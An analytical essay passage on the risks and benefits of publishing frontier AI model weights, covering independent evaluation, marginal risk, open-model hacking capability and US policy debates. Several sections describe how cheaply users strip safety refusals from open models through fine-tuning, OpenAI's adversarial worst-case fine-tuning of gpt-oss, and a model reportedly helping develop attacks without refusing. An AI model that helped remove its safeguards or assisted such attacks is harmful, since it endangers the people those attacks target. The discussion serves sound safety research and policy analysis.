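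In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so evaluators should see the material and report their conclusions. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether this will create meaningful oversight. The main difficulty is that the company being examined chooses its examiners and can cut evidence from their reports. Researchers can download an open-weight model without being chosen by its developer, and the developer does not get to edit their papers.

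*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a GovAI paper that Casper and seven others published in September 2026, recommends that developers give independent evaluators employee-like access to their systems, staff and documents. The assessments should run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear procedures for raising urgent concerns. This would supply much of the information that Casper and colleagues found missing from black-box audits in 2024, and would be more secure than publishing the model's weights.

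Open weights and structured access therefore help researchers answer different questions. With open weights, anyone can study how a particular model works and challenge what others say about it. Structured access can show how a company trains, guards and uses its models, including unreleased ones, but only to the people the company admits. A developer could also give many more researchers white-box access without publishing the weights, so the benefits of inspection do not by themselves require a public release. Public release is more useful when the developer has something to hide, because the developer cannot then deny critics access to the model.

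## The case for restricting frontier weights, and the replies

The case for restricting frontier weights usually rests on four premises: developers cannot take back published weights, users can remove the safeguards, nobody can monitor what people do with private copies, and the possible harm grows as models become more capable. Someone who accepts all four can still support publishing most models, because the case only concerns those that could do serious damage. Much of the dispute is about which models those are and how much publishing their weights adds to the risk.

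### Publication is permanent

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its July 2026 comparison of open and closed models, AISI treats the release of a model with dangerous capabilities as a persistent and irreversible misuse risk. It also counts permanence as a benefit, since no provider can change or withdraw the model its users have.

Defenders of open models can reply that thieves might steal a closed model's weights, which would leave the developer just as helpless. That's true, but a developer can guard against theft, whereas publishing the weights guarantees that everyone can get them.

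A developer can at least look for problems before it publishes. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A delay like this gives defenders a head start, but it doesn't address flaws that people discover after the release.

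How much permanence matters depends on the harm. A model that can exploit today's software becomes less useful to criminals as owners install patches, although the PHP episode showed that many never do. The risk from a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus would last much longer.

### Users can remove safeguards

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the refusals depend on the same weights that users can retrain. In a November report written with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of removing the safeguards from a leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Often an attacker doesn't need to remove them. When AISI tested recent open models for hacking ability, it found that the safeguards barely interfered.

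People also trick closed models into helping them, but the models' developers can block a trick once they notice it. A more convincing reply would be an open model that stays harmless after someone tampers with it. Two studies published in August 2025 tested how close developers could get to building one.

Before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Even then, gpt-oss did worse than o3,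 a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk in both fields. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models, but it did not advance much beyond them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

Testing the model an attacker could make from a release is much more informative than testing the version the developer ships. But gpt-oss passed because it wasn't capable enough to cross the threshold, and none of its safeguards withstood the attack, so the result is weak evidence about the safety of publishing a stronger model. OpenAI also chose the tests and the threshold itself. When it delayed the release in July 2025, citing safety, Özcan and colleagues pointed out that its assessment was voluntary and had no external oversight.

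In the other study, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build protection into the model from the start by removing text about dangerous biology from the training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data, and then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. Those models resisted as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, whereas safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

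Filtering has a serious gap, however, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody put it in the prompt or a search tool fetched it. The models were also small, and a much larger one might infer some of what the filter removed. Hacking would probably be harder to filter out than biology, because repairing software takes much of the same knowledge as attacking it.

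In July 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mentioned research by AE Studio and Anthropic on "modular training strategies" as another promising way to make open models safer. Leading open models do not yet seem to have such protection against being used for hacking. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, helped develop attacks without refusing when the British and American government institutes tested it.

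### Nobody can monitor private copies

The developer of a closed model can look for suspicious requests, block them and ban the user. A developer can do none of this when a copy of the model runs on somebody else's machines.

Hosts such as Together AI can fill part of this gap by refusing requests or closing accounts, much as OpenAI does. But Prakash promises customers privacy, and a host with zero data retention has little to examine when it later suspects misuse. A criminal can also choose a host that doesn't check for misuse. Governments have some influence over the supply of hardware and services, and Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still work after weights are published if they target the right chokepoints.

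Criminals may already be benefiting from open-weight models. In late September and early October 2026, intruders breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool running on an open-weight DeepSeek model. The reports make misuse of open models a practical concern, but they don't establish whether the attacker could have done the same with a different tool or model.

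### How much a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, offered an early framework for answering that question. One of the authors, the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang, is also a co-founder of Together AI, so Prakash's company has a link to the research as well as to the business. They proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm that releasing the weights adds to what people could already do with closed models and other tools:

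marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

To assess the marginal risk of an open model, an analyst specifies the threat and examines the existing risk and defences. She then estimates how much risk the release adds and how hard it would be to defend against, and states her uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found the research of the time too thin to establish this marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. They also found that researchers often disagreed because they had studied different parts of the problem. The lack of evidence for added risk in 2024 was a good reason not to assume the worst, but it did not show that the risk was zero.

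Suppose a criminal wants to break into a hospital's network and demand a ransom. He already has public hacking tools and an older open model. He can also try a closed frontier model, but its developer may block his requests or ban him. His best option gives him a 10 percent chance of success. The table follows three releases, using invented figures.

| Release | Chance before | Chance after | Added by the release |
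|---|---|---|---|
| An open model little better than older ones | 10% | 11% | 1 point |
| An open model close to the frontier | 11% | 30% | 19 points |
| A similar model from another developer, two months later | 30% | 31% | 1 point |

The model close to the frontier adds a lot even if an equally capable closed model has been on sale for months, because the closed model's filters and bans kept the criminal from using it freely. A fair comparison has to include those restrictions. The last row shows how the method can mislead. The later developer can truthfully say that its release adds almost nothing, and so can every developer after it, even though the criminal's chances have tripled since the start.

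Defenders' use of the model also affects the figures. If the hospital's security staff use the near-frontier model to find and fix vulnerabilities first, the criminal's chance might rise only to 15 percent. An estimate made at release can also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that further fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections after release, and recommends new evaluations when specified changes occur.

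### How close open models are to the frontier

Open models are now about three months behind closed ones in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took the leading open models on 3 December and measured how much earlier a publicly available closed model had first matched their scores on a common index. The gap was 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. The true gap may be larger, because companies may reach these scores privately before they release a model.

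Estimates for hacking vary more. AISI put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. One of its tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier, and cost an estimated $46 a run compared with $85 for Opus. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so real attacks would be harder.

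The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found the model as capable at hacking as a closed model four months older. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that the research group Epoch AI later placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models. CAISI reported that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a harder test built from 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, while The Decoder put the average for the leading American models at 76.2 percent. The House Homeland Security Committee nonetheless warned against still assuming that Chinese models are safely six months behind in hacking. It cited an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a closed model considered too dangerous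 for general release five months earlier.

The gap between closed and open models matters because it gives defenders with access to closed models time to find and repair weaknesses before everyone has the same tools. It also limits what one country can achieve by restricting its own developers. If a foreign company publishes a comparable model three months later, keeping an American model closed delays wide access by only about three months, which may be valuable for patching software but is very little time for developing a vaccine.

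### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, reports suggested that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Nvidia, combined the arguments above in an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Most of it is about competition, cost and customers' control of their own technology, which are also Prakash's main themes. But the signatories went further than he has on safety, writing that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", because many researchers can find weaknesses and develop safeguards, and because a few closed models would be single points of failure.

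They also acknowledged "real and distinct risks". They wrote that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists Together AI among the more than 270 organisations, including OpenAI and Google, that had signed by 3 August, though it was not one of the original 25. The list names only organisations, so Prakash did not sign in his own name. But the company he runs has endorsed the claim that openness may be an important path to safety, which is closer to the view people attribute to him than anything in his own statements.

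Anthropic did not sign the letter, and three days later it published Amodei's reply (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

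He disagreed with the signatories about who benefits when everyone has a powerful model. In his main example, a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence takes years even if all goes well. He asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and said the tests should settle whether open models are riskier. He also wanted tighter controls on chips and action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of someone else's.

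Amodei's proposal is more reasonable than a ban, but it would affect open developers more than closed ones. If a closed model fails a test, its developer can add filters, restrict who uses it and try again. Those measures stop working once the weights are published, so the developer of an open model might have to retrain it or keep it closed. For the most capable models, mandatory testing could therefore become a restriction on open weights in practice. Whether that is justified depends on where the threshold is and who sets it, and Anthropic, which sells closed models, has an interest in both. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work and would need China's cooperation.

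### US policy since the letter

The US government has so far taken the opposite approach. On 4 August the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for testing new models before release. According to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, people familiar with the framework told reporters that it asks companies to voluntarily submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities and leaves out American open-weight models. Open models could face review later if their capabilities jump. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, and Hess (2026) added in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The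 Many Open Questions* which models it covers.

The exemption seems to conflict with the argument from permanence, because the government would test models that developers can still correct and skip those nobody can recall. It makes more sense as a judgement about marginal risk. As long as American open models are six months behind the frontier, they add less to what attackers can already get from Chinese ones. That reasoning would fail as soon as an American company published an open model at the frontier.

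The US government had not banned Chinese open models either. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October, the government had not put any Chinese developer on its export blacklist over distillation, although Z.ai was already on the list. The House Homeland Security Committee's November recommendations begin with building an American alternative and finding out where Chinese models are running. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, had likewise urged the government to make safer American open models a national priority.

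### Does spreading control make people safer?

Prakash's worry about a few corporations controlling AI is the best reason to accept some of these risks. If only three companies had highly capable AI, they could use it to favour their own political interests, and a government that controlled them could do far worse. Open weights reduce that danger but also strengthen attackers.

Which effect is larger depends partly on how many people it takes to cause the harm. Suppose five companies hold a dangerous model and each has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster with it. The chance of at least one disaster is about 5 percent. If 10,000 people hold it and each has a 0.01 percent chance, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 percent. These figures are invented and assume that the holders act independently and that nobody can stop them, but they show why spreading a capability can be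 dangerous even if almost everyone who receives it is trustworthy.

The calculation doesn't apply to abuses that depend on having an advantage over others. A company can't charge monopoly prices for something its customers can download, and a government gains less from a powerful model if its opponents have a similar one. So Prakash's argument is strong for markets and political influence, weaker for hacking, and weakest for biological weapons, where one attacker could harm millions and defenders need years to respond. The case for openness would be stronger with good defences and much weaker if a model let one person do irreparable harm.

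His argument also depends on open weights spreading power, which they do only partly. Training and running large models still takes chips that few organisations own. The House Homeland Security Committee describes open releases as a deliberate Chinese strategy to create lasting dependence. It also reports that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A business that leaves OpenAI for a Chinese open model has a new supplier to worry about, although it can keep the weights it has already downloaded. Open weights also don't address what Amodei calls his primary concern, an authoritarian government that trains a powerful model in secret and keeps it to itself.

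### Matching openness to risk

Özcan and colleagues propose that the degree of openness should depend on how well a developer has demonstrated that release is safe. Most models could remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeds a risk threshold but would be valuable to science, the developer could let only verified researchers download it, much as UK Biobank vets the people who use its health data. Other researchers could work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can run experiments but can't download the weights. If no arrangement is safe enough, the developer shouldn't release the model at all.

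This would preserve much of the research value of open weights at the frontier and leave Prakash's customers with most of the models they use now. It would answer his argument about power less well, since only developers and a small vetted group would have the most capable models. Özcan and colleagues accept that capabilities might eventually exceed every safe tier and leave most of the world without access.

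The tiers would also be hard to enforce. A single researcher could make a restricted model public by leaking it. Companies disagree about what is too dangerous, and Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek openly published an updated R1 that scored higher on general tests. Those tests did not measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous than its scores suggest, but no common standard required DeepSeek to check before publishing it.
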